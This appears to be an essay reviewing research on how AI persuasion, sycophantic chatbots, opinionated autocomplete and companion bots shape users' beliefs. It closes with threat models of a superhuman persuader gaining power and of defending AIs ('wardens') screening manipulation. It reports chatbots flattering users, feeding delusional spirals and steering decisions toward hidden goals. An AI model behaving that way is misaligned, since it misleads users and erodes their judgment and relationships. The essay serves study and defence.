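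McKenna's point about resources is weaker than it was, at least for operators. IntelEye could download a model instead of building one. Cheap access lets more people into the marketplace, including campaigners who could never have paid for a research department, but also people who want to pose as a crowd. The few companies whose chatbots most people consult still have influence. If their models leave out the same argument, millions of users may never come across it, even if nobody intended the omission.

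### The cost of distrusting everything

Believing nothing an AI says can be risky. Someone who rejects a claim because it came from a chatbot is judging it by its source, as is someone who accepts it for that reason. Suppose a chatbot correctly warns a man that two of his medicines are dangerous together. If he dismisses the warning because a machine gave it, instead of taking five minutes to check with a pharmacist, he may come to serious harm.

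McKenna argues that people have no general reason to trust AI less than they trust each other. Chatbots make things up and have biases, but people also lie and make mistakes. A friend who knows the subject well would be the best source on why the Gaddafi regime fell in Libya, but a chatbot would be better than a friend who doesn't. This comparison leaves out operators who want to deceive, so it doesn't justify trusting every chatbot. But it suggests that the people who were unmoved by an AI label in the British experiment were not simply careless, because the label gives little evidence about whether a particular claim is true.

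Distrust can also make people ignore each other. If ten nurses had each found out separately about the maternity ward, and the woman took their ten reports for one operator's accounts, she would be 67% confident when she should be 99.9%. She might not join the campaign to save the ward until it was too late. Schroeder and colleagues warn that people could accuse real users of being bots to discredit them, and that some operators may welcome exposure because it spreads confusion.

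People who stop trusting strangers online have to trust someone else. Schroeder and colleagues expect some to turn to professional journalists, which could leave them better informed. Others may decide whom to trust by follower counts, verification badges and fame, which would give even more influence to the celebrities and politicians who already have the largest audiences.

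## Influence that does not arrive as an argument

To judge an argument or its source, a hearer must start from a claim that somebody has made. Premise (1) of the sameness argument was that a persuader influences a hearer only through messages she evaluates. That premise is hardest to defend when she has no argument to evaluate and little reason to look for one.

An unexplained verdict is a mild example. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which people judged whether 12 faces looked more happy or more sad overall, then saw a biased AI system's answer without any reasons. When the system disagreed, they switched to its answer 33% of the time. The researchers had told them that the system was trained for the task, so switching wasn't foolish. Anyone who has learned to resist authority would know to ask for reasons,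 but people are less likely to ask when a chatbot tells them they were right.

### A chatbot that takes the user's side

A visitor to a park without bins hung some rubbish on a tree and asked on Reddit whether that was all right. The most popular answer was that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply called the intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate, according to The Decoder.

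One example comes from research on sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with and flatter users even when they are wrong. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the preprint of a paper that appeared in *Science* in 2026. They used 2,000 Reddit posts in which the writer had asked whether they were in the wrong in a personal conflict, and other users had voted that they were. On average, the models told the writer they were not at fault in 51% of these cases. Newer models may do better or worse.

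Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people each discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some talked to a version that endorsed what they had done, and others to a version that didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In a separate experiment, 804 people read about an invented conflict and a single AI reply, and the differences were larger, at 2 points and 1.5 points. In both experiments, people rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again.

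Both experiments compared one chatbot with another and had no group that talked to nobody, so it is hard to tell how far flattery moved people from where they would otherwise have been. In the invented conflicts, the alternative to flattery was a reply that sided with the human voters, so some of the 2-point difference may come from people accepting criticism.

Still, flattery gets past ordinary vigilance unusually easily. Sperber and colleagues described how listeners compare a new claim with what they already believe and examine it more closely if the two conflict. A flatterer repeats what the listener already believes, so there is never a conflict. She would have to notice what the flatterer left out. Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or that person's point of view. A user could ask about these, but she has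 little reason to when she has just been told that she behaved well.

### Warnings that lower trust and change little else

If people knew that a chatbot would agree with them whatever they had done, they might ignore its agreement. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested this with 2,610 people, who again discussed a real conflict. Everyone talked to a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable".

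The four groups differed only in the banner above the chat. The first group had no banner. The second read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The third read that the chatbot was AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The fourth read the same warning, plus a statement that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being. The table gives how each of the others differed from the first, in standard deviations.

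| Outcome | AI label | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and its harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | under 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | under 0.08 either way | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| How far the user felt in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
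| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The AI label had no detectable effect on any outcome, which agrees with the British experiment on political persuasion. Both explicit warnings reliably reduced people's trust in the chatbot, but neither reliably changed how strongly people felt they were in the right or whether they meant to apologise, make amends or change their own behaviour. People who saw the warnings also felt just as understood, validated and cared for as people who saw no banner.

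The contrast between what people thought of the chatbot and how it affected them is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. A change of 0.11 in how objective the chatbot seemed counted as a real effect, while a nearly equal change of 0.09 in how right people felt did not. Ibrahim and colleagues had also decided in advance to call a warning ineffective only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15. For how right people felt, the data were consistent with an improvement of up to about 0.2 from either explicit warning. The warnings may therefore have helped a little, but almost certainly less than the card that revealed a political chatbot's purpose, which reduced persuasion by a quarter of a standard deviation.

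Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons why the warnings did so little. People may discount a chatbot on reflection but still respond to feeling understood, which the warnings did not reduce. They may accept that flattery works on other people but doubt that it works on them. Or the warnings may lead them to think they understand the system, and so to rely on it more.

The second of these reasons is hard to reconcile with Orchinik and Rand's experiments, where an equally general warning nearly halved the effect of political persuasion. A better explanation may be that warnings make people defend their own position, as Wood and Quinn described. That helps against an opponent, but a flatterer already agrees with the user, so defending her position would mean thinking of more support for what the flatterer is saying when she needs to look for flaws in her own case.

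People also respond to human flattery that they can see through. In 2010 Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta published several experiments on insincere flattery. In one, according to their university, HKUST, 55 students received a blatantly flattering leaflet from an invented department store. The researchers measured the students' immediate and more considered reactions to the store, and asked about their attitudes and shopping intentions again three days later. People consciously corrected for the flattery, but their immediate reaction remained more favourable. The immediate reaction influenced what followed more than the considered one did, according to a summary by the American Marketing Association, whose journal published the work.

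The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because liking a shop is different from believing that you were right to shout at your sister. But the leaflet results show that seeing through flattery was an unreliable defence well before chatbots, even when a shop printed the same leaflet for everybody. Chan and Sengupta also found ways to narrow the gap between the two reactions, which gives some hope that better warnings are possible.

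### How a perfect reasoner can learn nothing from a flatterer

Flattery can also mislead someone who has no feelings about it. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show this with a learner who follows Bayes' rule exactly. From her initial evidence, d₀, she assigns each possible hypothesis h a probability, p(h|d₀). She then picks a guess, h*, in proportion to these probabilities and tells it to a chatbot. For example, if she thinks a hypothesis is 70% likely, she has a 70% chance of picking it.

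An honest chatbot would ignore her guess and reply with an example of what actually happens in the world. With enough such examples, her beliefs would settle on the truth, provided it was among the hypotheses she had considered. A sycophantic chatbot replies with the sort of example she would expect to see if h* were true. She doesn't know this, takes the example (d₁) as fresh evidence, and updates:

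new belief in h = p(d₁|h) × p(h|d₀) ÷ [the sum of p(d₁|h) × p(h|d₀) over every h]

The denominator is the probability she assigned to seeing d₁, given everything she believed. It is also exactly how often the chatbot produces d₁, because the chatbot drew its example from her guess and she drew her guess from her beliefs. When we average over all the guesses she might have made and all the examples she might have received, these two probabilities cancel and leave p(h|d₀), the belief she started with.

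Take 90 mothers who each think it twice as likely as not that the tutoring scheme works. Sixty of them tell the chatbot that they suspect it works, and 30 that they suspect it doesn't. As before, a scheme that works produces a favourable result two times in three, and a useless one produces a favourable result one time in three. The chatbot gives each mother a result of the kind her suspicion predicts:

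- Of the 60 who suspect it works, 40 get a favourable result and 20 an unfavourable one.
- Of the 30 who suspect it doesn't, 10 get a favourable result and 20 an unfavourable one.

The 50 mothers with a favourable result move from 67% to 80%, and the 40 with an unfavourable result move from 67% to 50%. Their average is still 67%, and would be whether or not the scheme worked, because the chatbot did not use the facts about it. An honest chatbot's answers would have raised the average to 70% if the scheme worked and lowered it to 60% if it didn't.

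Now suppose each mother gets twelve results, all chosen to suit her first suspicion. A typical mother who suspected the scheme works sees eight favourable results and four unfavourable, and ends at odds of 32 to 1, or 97%, that it works. A typical mother who suspected it doesn't work sees the reverse and ends up 89% sure that it is useless. Almost everyone is now confident, but the group knows no more than it did at the start. If the scheme is in fact useless, 60 of the 90 began with the wrong suspicion, and most of them are now nearly certain that it works.

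This is a form of selected evidence, but nobody is promoting a side. If the mother asks who gains from her believing in the scheme, she will find no one, because the same chatbot is telling her neighbour the opposite. She would need to ask how her own question shaped the answer, and people rarely ask that even when no chatbot is involved. Batista and Griffiths cite research on web searches in which people typed phrases such as "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects" and didn't correct for the one-sided results they got.

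### The number game

Batista and Griffiths tested whether real people behave like this learner by adapting a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Their 557 participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people think of something narrower, such as "increases by 2". Over three rounds, participants guessed the rule, rated how likely their guess was to be correct from 0 to 100, and received another sequence from GPT-5.1.

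The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its sequences across five groups. Every sequence in the confirming, disconfirming and random groups obeyed the true rule. Someone who had guessed "increases by 2" might see 8-10-12 in the confirming group and 2-8-14 in the disconfirming group. The random group saw sequences from a fixed list, regardless of anyone's guess. In the other two groups the chatbot chose its own sequences, either with no special instructions about them or with instructions to praise people and make them feel clever.

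| Sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chatbot told to praise | 11.8% | not given here |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the ordinary chatbot found the rule about a fifth as often as people who saw random sequences, yet grew slightly more confident. More people dropped out of the random group than the confirming group before giving a final confidence rating, but too few to explain the difference. The result for ordinary GPT-5.1 is the most worrying because nobody had told it to flatter, though it may not have been flattering anyone. Someone running a number game who hears "increases by 2" might offer 8-10-12 just to continue the pattern, and Batista and Griffiths accept that following instructions or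 keeping a conversation coherent could produce the same behaviour. The puzzle was also abstract, took about five minutes and had nothing at stake.

In the experiment, sequences chosen to contradict a person's guess helped only about half as often as sequences that ignored it. A user may therefore learn more by asking a chatbot her question without revealing her theory than by asking it to attack the theory, though the experiment didn't test this as a defence. Withholding the theory would work with an obliging human assistant too, and good managers already do something similar when they ask for everyone's opinion before giving their own.

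### A reasoner who knows about the flattery

Batista and Griffiths assumed that the learner trusts the chatbot completely. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a learner who doesn't. In each of 100 rounds, she says which of two claims she leans towards, and the chatbot replies with a piece of evidence. A fixed proportion of its replies are chosen to encourage her in that view as much as possible, and the rest are honest. The researchers counted how often she became 99% certain of the false claim.

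When the learner trusted a chatbot that always flattered her and could invent evidence, she became certain of a falsehood half the time. Limiting the chatbot to true facts helped but didn't solve the problem, because it could still choose which facts to mention. Chandra and colleagues then told the learner how the chatbot flatters but left her to estimate how often. She did far better, but when between 10% and 50% of the replies were flattery, she still became certain of the falsehood more often than with an honest chatbot. At higher rates she noticed and stopped listening. She found flattery made of true facts harder to detect than flattery made of inventions.

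This learner's remaining risk is small. If her understanding of the chatbot is correct, Bayes' rule ensures that she reaches 99% certainty of the falsehood in at most about one conversation in a hundred, averaged over all the rates of flattery she thought possible. Chandra and colleagues point out that even a tiny rate affects many people when a billion use chatbots. But in the simulation, the warning works almost as well as any warning could, which makes the weak results of Ibrahim and colleagues more striking. Their participants had good reason to discount the chatbot's approval and said they trusted it less, but this barely affected how they judged themselves.

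Within weeks of starting to talk to a chatbot, Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. Allan Brooks came to believe that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. According to Chandra and colleagues, both men eventually suspected the chatbot of flattering them but kept believing it for some time. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases. In the chat logs analysed in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), more than a third of the chatbots' messages presented the user or his ideas as highly significant, and the chatbots sometimes dismissed evidence against those ideas. These cases were collected because they went wrong, so they can't show how common such episodes are or how many of these people would have become deluded anyway.

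### Suggestions that become the writer's own words

A flattered user knows that someone has praised her, but the woman in the earlier example, who accepted a writing assistant's suggestions for her post about a housing scheme, may not realise that anyone has tried to influence her. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the first experimental evidence that this can happen. In the experiment, 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an assistant that favoured one side or the other. The assistant affected the views people expressed in their posts, as assessed by 500 independent judges, and the views they reported in a survey afterwards.

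Members of the same team, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, published two further experiments in March 2026, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote alone. A second saw AI suggestions of about 24 words that favoured testing, which they could accept with a single key. A third read the AI's arguments as a list, then wrote without help.

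People who wrote with the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people who wrote alone. On a 0 to 100 scale that would be about 12 points, roughly the effect of a whole conversation with a persuasive chatbot in the debating experiments, though the two kinds of study measured different opinions in different ways. The list of arguments had less effect than the assistant, even though both groups saw the same case for testing. The information therefore can't account for the whole effect, and something about seeing it mid-sentence while writing must have added to it.

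About 30% of the people with the AI assistant never accepted a suggestion, but their views shifted too, so refusing suggestions isn't a reliable defence. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that roughly three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had asked for their opinions weeks earlier to measure how far each person moved. They warned some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither made a noticeable difference. This result is worse for warnings than the flattery result, because an assistant that argues for a policy is a kind of advocate, and warnings had worked well when the advocate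 was a chatbot that people talked to.

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments couldn't identify the mechanism. People may change their stated opinion to match what they have written, infer their opinion from it, or simply find the assistant's points easier to recall. *Reactive Writers* (2026) observed people using such an assistant and suggests how the process starts. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. Once they had reworded a suggestion in their own style and added their own experiences, its slant became part of their reasoning. The study wasn't designed to prove cause and effect. If its account is right, premise (1) still holds in its weak form, because the writers could judge each suggestion, though they couldn't judge the ideas they would have had without the assistant.

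Whether autocomplete that shifts a writer's opinions counts as manipulation depends on the definition, but this kind of influence comes closer than flattery to being something only a machine can do. Researchers knew long before language models that getting people to write something can change what they think. But a person using this method would have to sit beside the writer and finish her sentences, and the writer would soon find that intolerable. Her experience with people gives her no reason to be wary of a feature that saves her some typing.

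Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. That seems a sensible way to keep the assistant's ideas from influencing one's own before they are on paper, but the experiments haven't tested it. They also measured only short-term effects, so they don't show whether the shift fades, as the effect of a persuasive conversation mostly does, or builds up in someone who writes with the same assistant every day.

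### Months with a companion

Some people use chatbots as friends or partners, and friends influence people in many ways besides argument. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults in which 33% had turned to AI for company, conversation or emotional support in the past year, and 8% did so every week. Most of them used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, not companion apps.

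The same people then talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers had adjusted the model's internal workings to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, displayed emotion, claimed experiences of their own and expressed interest in the user. On a scale from 0 to 100, people assigned to them felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and about 10 points more understood. They were also slightly more likely (2.7 points) to rely on the chatbot, for example by acting on its advice. A moderately warm chatbot produced the most attachment, and the very warm one put people off.

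At first people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet their sadness at parting from the chatbot increased over the month. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Using a warm version for a month had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health.

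People who had used a warm version of the chatbot for a month were about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious and have feelings. A separate group that had only one conversation showed no clear change a month later. Nobody had argued with these people about consciousness, although a chatbot that talks about its experiences gives them something like testimony. They seem to have picked up the belief from how the chatbot behaved, much as people absorb attitudes from friends without debating them.

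People don't seem to need a purpose-built chatbot to form this kind of attachment. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, gave 110 users of AI companions a new, generic chatbot, and by the third week the users saw it much as they saw their own companions. In interviews for *Large Language Lovers* (2026), one person in a relationship with an AI reported leaving their religion under its influence, and another reported a better marriage. These are large changes, but their causes are self-reported, and someone might leave a religion for many reasons.

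None of these studies measured whether someone who is attached to a chatbot becomes easier to persuade about something else, such as a vote or a purchase. That is the evidence most needed here, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Users of the warm versions relied on them slightly more. But in the spoken conversations that Frantzi and colleagues studied, flattering behaviour made the AI seem more persuasive without changing opinions any further. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of secret arguments from a familiar chatbot had very little effect, although that chatbot was an assistant and its users had no reason to be attached to it. The studies also don't show how a companion chatbot compares with a human friend or partner, who can persuade people of a great deal, or whether a warning about a companion would help someone who already loves it.

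### Yes-men for everyone

Rulers have long attracted people who agree with them. Chandra and colleagues mention King Lear, and say that agreement from subordinates may explain why some very rich or powerful people seem detached from reality. Agreement between equals can also do harm, as when adolescent friends keep validating each other's worries and become more anxious and depressed. None of the three defences reliably protects people from this kind of influence, so a chatbot that flatters its users exploits the same weakness that human flatterers do. That fits the sameness claim and counts against the sufficiency claim for both human and AI flatterers.

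Chatbots can expose a person to more flattery than human flatterers do. Courtiers expected to gain something, so only people with something to give attracted many of them. A chatbot costs its user little or nothing, doesn't get bored by the tenth retelling of a quarrel, and is available at three in the morning, when a friend would be asleep. Developers may encourage this flattery without meaning to because, as Kirk and colleagues point out, they usually train models on people's ratings of single conversations, which is when a warm manner appeals most.

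Privacy also removes the check that onlookers place on human flattery, which appeals much less to them than to the person receiving it. A friend who hears only one side of a quarrel may take that side, but he may also know the other person or mention the quarrel to someone who does, whereas nobody overhears a conversation with the chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues cite another experiment in which flattering AI left people less satisfied with their dealings with other people. If that effect lasts, people who rely on such a chatbot may gradually see less of the friends who would have told them to apologise.

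## A persuader whose arguments no person can check

Someone who lost an argument to a debater or a current chatbot could probably find most of the flaws in the opponent's case, given a free week and a good library. A superintelligent persuader's arguments might have flaws that people could not find even then. Nobody has built such a system, so any claim about how people would fare against it is extrapolated from weaker systems or from theory.

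### How a flawed argument could pass for a sound one

If Deutsch is right that human minds can understand anything, a listener could follow every step of a superintelligence's argument, but she might not live long enough to finish. At one minute per step and 2,000 hours a year, an argument of ten million steps would take her about 83 years to check. If only one step were wrong and she checked 1,000 at random, she would have a one in 10,000 chance of finding it.

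A persuader would give her a summary instead of asking her to read all that, and the summary of a flawed argument could read exactly like the summary of a sound one. The arguments would still differ in merit, as stated in premise (2), but she couldn't tell which one had been summarized.

How much she should believe then depends on how often false claims come with arguments that convince her. Suppose she gives a surprising claim a 5% chance of being true, and true claims always come with a convincing argument. If one false claim in ten also does, a convincing argument should raise her confidence to about 34%. If nine in ten do, her confidence should rise only to about 5.5%. And if a persuader can make a convincing case for anything, being convinced gives her no evidence that the claim is true.

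In *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, Wojtowicz (2024) gives a mathematical reason to expect that computing power favours the persuader. His persuader has a stock of facts and looks for a selection that will raise a listener's confidence in a claim above a threshold. This was easy with the tutoring scheme, because the persuader could pick the favourable results. But facts often change each other's meaning. A sighting of a suspect's car outside a burgled house looks bad for the suspect until the jury hears that the car was missing that day, and bad again if he reported it missing only after the burglary. Thirty such facts allow more than a billion selections, and each further fact doubles the number.

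Wojtowicz proves that this problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution can be checked quickly, but most computer scientists believe no method can find one quickly in every case. He thinks this helps explain why facts that were public all along can still persuade people. They could have put the case together themselves, but that would have taken far more work than accepting it from someone else.

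However, a quick check can show only whether the selection is convincing, not whether the conclusion is true. The theorem also limits the persuader. Even a superintelligence couldn't try every selection from 300 interacting facts, though it might not need to find the best one.

The politician in *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* has a more ordinary problem. The case against her adviser is easy to understand, but she hears it from her AI and from six other sources that all trace back to that AI. When she asks for the evidence on the other side, as critical thinking recommends, the AI gives her the weakest counterarguments available. She also has good reason to trust it, because the last time she dismissed its warnings, about an infrastructure bill, her state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs.

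### Whether suspicion could be planted too

Tanaka (2025), in *The Indistinguishability of Truth and Perfect Persuasion*, argues that staying suspicious wouldn't protect her either, because a clever enough manipulator could have planted the suspicion. If she begins to suspect her suspicion, he could have planted that too, and so on without end. Tanaka concludes that the person or machine being persuaded can't tell perfect persuasion from truth.

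The evidence comes from chats in which Tanaka was the persuader and a language model was the target. Tanaka asked leading questions about Japanese society, and the model answered with research that supported a theory Tanaka hadn't yet shown it. When Tanaka revealed the theory, the model called it a perfect fit. After Tanaka pointed out how the questions had led the model to that conclusion, it gave the theory a 95% chance of being right and put the chance that Tanaka had manipulated it at up to 30%.

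This is very weak evidence, because one person ran the chats and chatbots tend to agree with whoever is talking to them. (LessWrong automatically rejected the write-up under its rule against text written with heavy AI help.) The two figures are compatible, since manipulation can leave someone with a true belief, as it did with the voters who heard good arguments for protecting the environment.

The regress doesn't depend on the chats, though. It resembles Descartes' thought that a demon might be deceiving him about everything, and it shows that nothing a listener thinks of during a conversation can make her certain that nobody is manipulating her. But two situations can feel the same without being equally likely. A vivid dream can feel like waking life, and people still don't think they are as likely to be asleep as awake.

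Tanaka reasons that a receiver can check whether a speaker's words are consistent but can't read his intentions from them. She can also check the words against evidence from outside the conversation. If a persuader tells her that a bridge is safe, she can see whether it stands up, and eloquence won't change the result.

The regress is a serious problem only when the persuader controls nearly everything the listener can check, which is roughly the politician's situation. Human manipulators have long tried to create this situation. Iago makes Othello suspect Desdemona and Cassio, the two people who could have told him the truth, and cult leaders teach their members that outsiders' doubts are a sign of malice. The usual remedy is to talk to somebody the manipulator hasn't reached. This would work against an AI too, as long as the listener could still find such a person.

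### Reasons to expect a limit

Tanaka's argument assumes a persuader who never fails, but there are several reasons to doubt that such a persuader is possible. One is that people are hard to predict. A persuader that could predict a listener's next reply correctly nine times in ten would get ten replies in a row right only about 35% of the time. This is a bigger obstacle in a speech or post, which the persuader has to plan in advance, than in a conversation, where it can adjust after every reply.

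An AI would also need practice. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the days of GPT-3, calculates that $100 million, which a large company could afford, would pay for 30 million ten-minute chats with people at $20 an hour. That is more than 500 times as many conversations as Hackenburg's team used to train the model that picked the most promising replies. Finding out what worked would be harder. The essay points out that what people say straight after a chat is a poor guide to whether they have changed their minds lastingly and will act differently. A system trained on those answers might only get better at winning short-lived agreement.

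Simulated listeners would be cheaper than real ones, but according to *My brush with superhuman persuasion*, an AI can learn to exploit them in ways that don't work on humans. The post predicts that a super-persuader will come from a company that trains its AI on many real users, for instance to sell them things. Sales would be a much better training signal than survey answers because they show what people actually do.

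*Risks from AI persuasion* also suggests that an AI could get round the fading without changing anyone's mind permanently, if it got people to trust it above other sources and to come back before that trust wore off. The essay gave a 15% chance that, at least a year before AI could make long-term plans, an AI could do this to about half the people it talked to, even after they had heard that it might lie to them. It gave a 30% chance that there would be an AI companion with as much influence as a charismatic partner. It called these numbers "very made-up", and they are useful mainly as a record of how uncertain people were.

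There may also be a limit to how persuasive anyone can be. A reader of *Slightly super persuasion will do* observed that the ability to persuade has long affected how many children people had, whereas mathematical ability hardly did. Humans may therefore already be close to the limit in persuasion but far from it in mathematics. Consistent with this, research on single messages summarised by Bocconi University suggests that increasing a model from 300 billion to 3 trillion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) might add less than one percentage point of persuasive power. But that result is about size, and in the debating experiments AI seemed to win largely by making more claims than people could. Humans may be close to the limit for persuasion at human speed, but a faster persuader might still do better.

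Finally, people can walk away. Hackenburg and colleagues note that how many people see digital content varies far more than how persuasive it is, so even a brilliant persuader achieves little without an audience. Walking away from a stranger who starts a conversation is easy, but walking away from a persuader who is also the best adviser available means losing that advice. *Powerful misaligned AIs* predicts that people who keep distrusting such an adviser will lose ground to rivals who trust it. If so, the politician could switch off her AI adviser at any time, but she would do worse at the next election.

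### A slight advantage might be enough

A limit to how persuasive an AI can be is reassuring only if it is low enough. *Slightly super persuasion will do* argues that it isn't, because Lenin and Hitler took over whole countries with human powers of persuasion. A slightly more persuasive AI could do the same by choosing human allies and helping them to power.

A friend of the post's author thought that society defends itself. A hacker can take over a computer suddenly, the friend argued, but people notice when something strange is going on, and they resist. The author replied that Lenin failed for years before a war gave him his opportunity, and that an AI could also wait, or support many candidates at once and concentrate on those who made progress.

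If 50 candidates each had an independent 5% chance of success, there would be a 92% chance that at least one succeeded. The friend argues that the chances wouldn't be independent, because once people had discovered one such scheme, they would look for others. Dictators relied on armed force as well as speeches, and the author concedes that most people with their ambitions fail.

Even so, these cases show that ordinary defences have sometimes failed disastrously against human persuaders. An AI could make such failures more common without any new method, just by being a little more persuasive than people and trying more often. That is a strong argument against the sufficiency claim, but it doesn't count against the sameness claim.

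### Refusing to be convinced

People have long defended themselves against arguments they can't fault by not changing their minds. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2019) describes how he came to adopt this defence. When he was young he read *Ages in Chaos*, Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric rewriting of ancient history, and thought it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and couldn't believe he had been so foolish. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him again, and this went on for several more rounds.

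He escaped by reading other cranks. Each seemed to have overwhelming evidence, but their theories contradicted one another. The story of Noah's flood, for example, can't be a memory of both the sinking of Atlantis and a shift in the Earth's orbit. So at least some of the arguments that had convinced him were wrong, and he concluded that his own sense of conviction about ancient history was worthless. He now believes the archaeology professors, and if someone shows him a brilliant argument about the Early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense but refuse to change his mind.

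Alexander calls this the correct Bayesian response. If false arguments in a field are as convincing as true ones, a convincing argument has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave his odds unchanged. This also makes Tanaka's regress somewhat less serious, because a listener who can't tell truth from perfect persuasion can keep the opinion she had before the persuader arrived, rather than being paralysed.

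This defence conflicts with the usual advice to think critically, because Alexander defers to authority instead of judging the argument on its merits, though one could call that critical thinking about his own reliability. It supports the sameness claim, since it was a sensible response to clever talkers long before computers and works the same way against a machine.

The defence also protects false beliefs. Alexander thinks most people are right to refuse any belief that sounds "weird", but he notes that "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird in some circles. He is glad that a few people lack the defence, because only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong.

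A law student commenting on the essay cited *Buck v. Bell*, in which the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation. The arguments for sterilisation seemed very convincing at the time, and only one judge, Pierce Butler, dissented. He gave no reasons, so he may have had a good answer to them or may simply have been unmoved. In a country that already took sterilisation for granted, a judge equally unmoved by the arguments against it would have kept allowing it.

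Alexander refuses to be persuaded by argument mainly in fields that he knows little about and where arguments are notoriously deceptive. Someone facing a superintelligence that could out-argue her on every subject would have to refuse everywhere, and she would lose most of what it could usefully teach her. The defence also stops only claims that sound strange, so it would miss the accusation against the politician's adviser, which sounds ordinary. Alexander could defer to professors, but that would be no protection if the experts had got their opinions from the same AI.

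### Asking another AI to read it first

Instead of refusing all arguments, a listener could have her own AI examine them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defended this idea in an online exchange with Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about the long-term risks of AI. Christiano imagined that automated systems would screen most messages before he saw them and tell him what effect each was meant to have. If a manipulator's AI can predict that a message will probably make him do something for a reason he wouldn't endorse, an equally capable AI on his side can predict that too. He would also want senders to put down a deposit or accept legal liability, so that they would be penalised even for an attack he discovered too late.

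Dai asked how the defending AI would recognise an attack that looked like an ordinary conversation. Suppose someone has an AI discuss ethics with Christiano, for years if necessary, until Christiano adopts a particular moral theory. Every message could be reasonable. Any error might be a philosophical one that neither Christiano nor his own AI could detect, because nobody has a reliable method for telling good philosophy from bad.

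Christiano replied with a simple version of the attack, in which the attacker's AI drafts several natural remarks at each turn and sends the one that pushes hardest towards the theory. An equally capable defender can see which way each remark pushes. One such push could be chance, but the defender should grow suspicious after several in the same direction.

He admitted a gap in this answer. Only the attacker has seen the drafts it threw away. If honest remarks went either way equally often, ten in a row pushing towards the theory would be a one-in-a-thousand coincidence. But if the theory was right and honest discussion tended to lead towards it, ten in a row would not be unusual. The mother who saw six favourable findings had the same problem, because she didn't know how many others the speaker had left out. Even if the defender's AI was as clever as the attacker's, it still wouldn't know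 what the attacker had discarded.

Dai also worried that if such filters treated an unexpected change of mind as a sign of manipulation, people's AIs might block a friend who had sincerely reached a new opinion. Opinions could then develop only in ways the filters predicted. Christiano thought people could put off the deepest moral questions until the most dangerous period was over. He compared the rest of the problem to computer security, which isn't especially hard in principle but might still be too hard for civilisation to handle.

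Two experiments have tried simpler versions of the idea. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people make four decisions with an AI's help, such as which candidate to hire or which fund to invest in. In two of the four, the AI had a hidden goal and tried to steer them towards a particular choice. Some participants also had a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation and could send them private advice but couldn't block anything.

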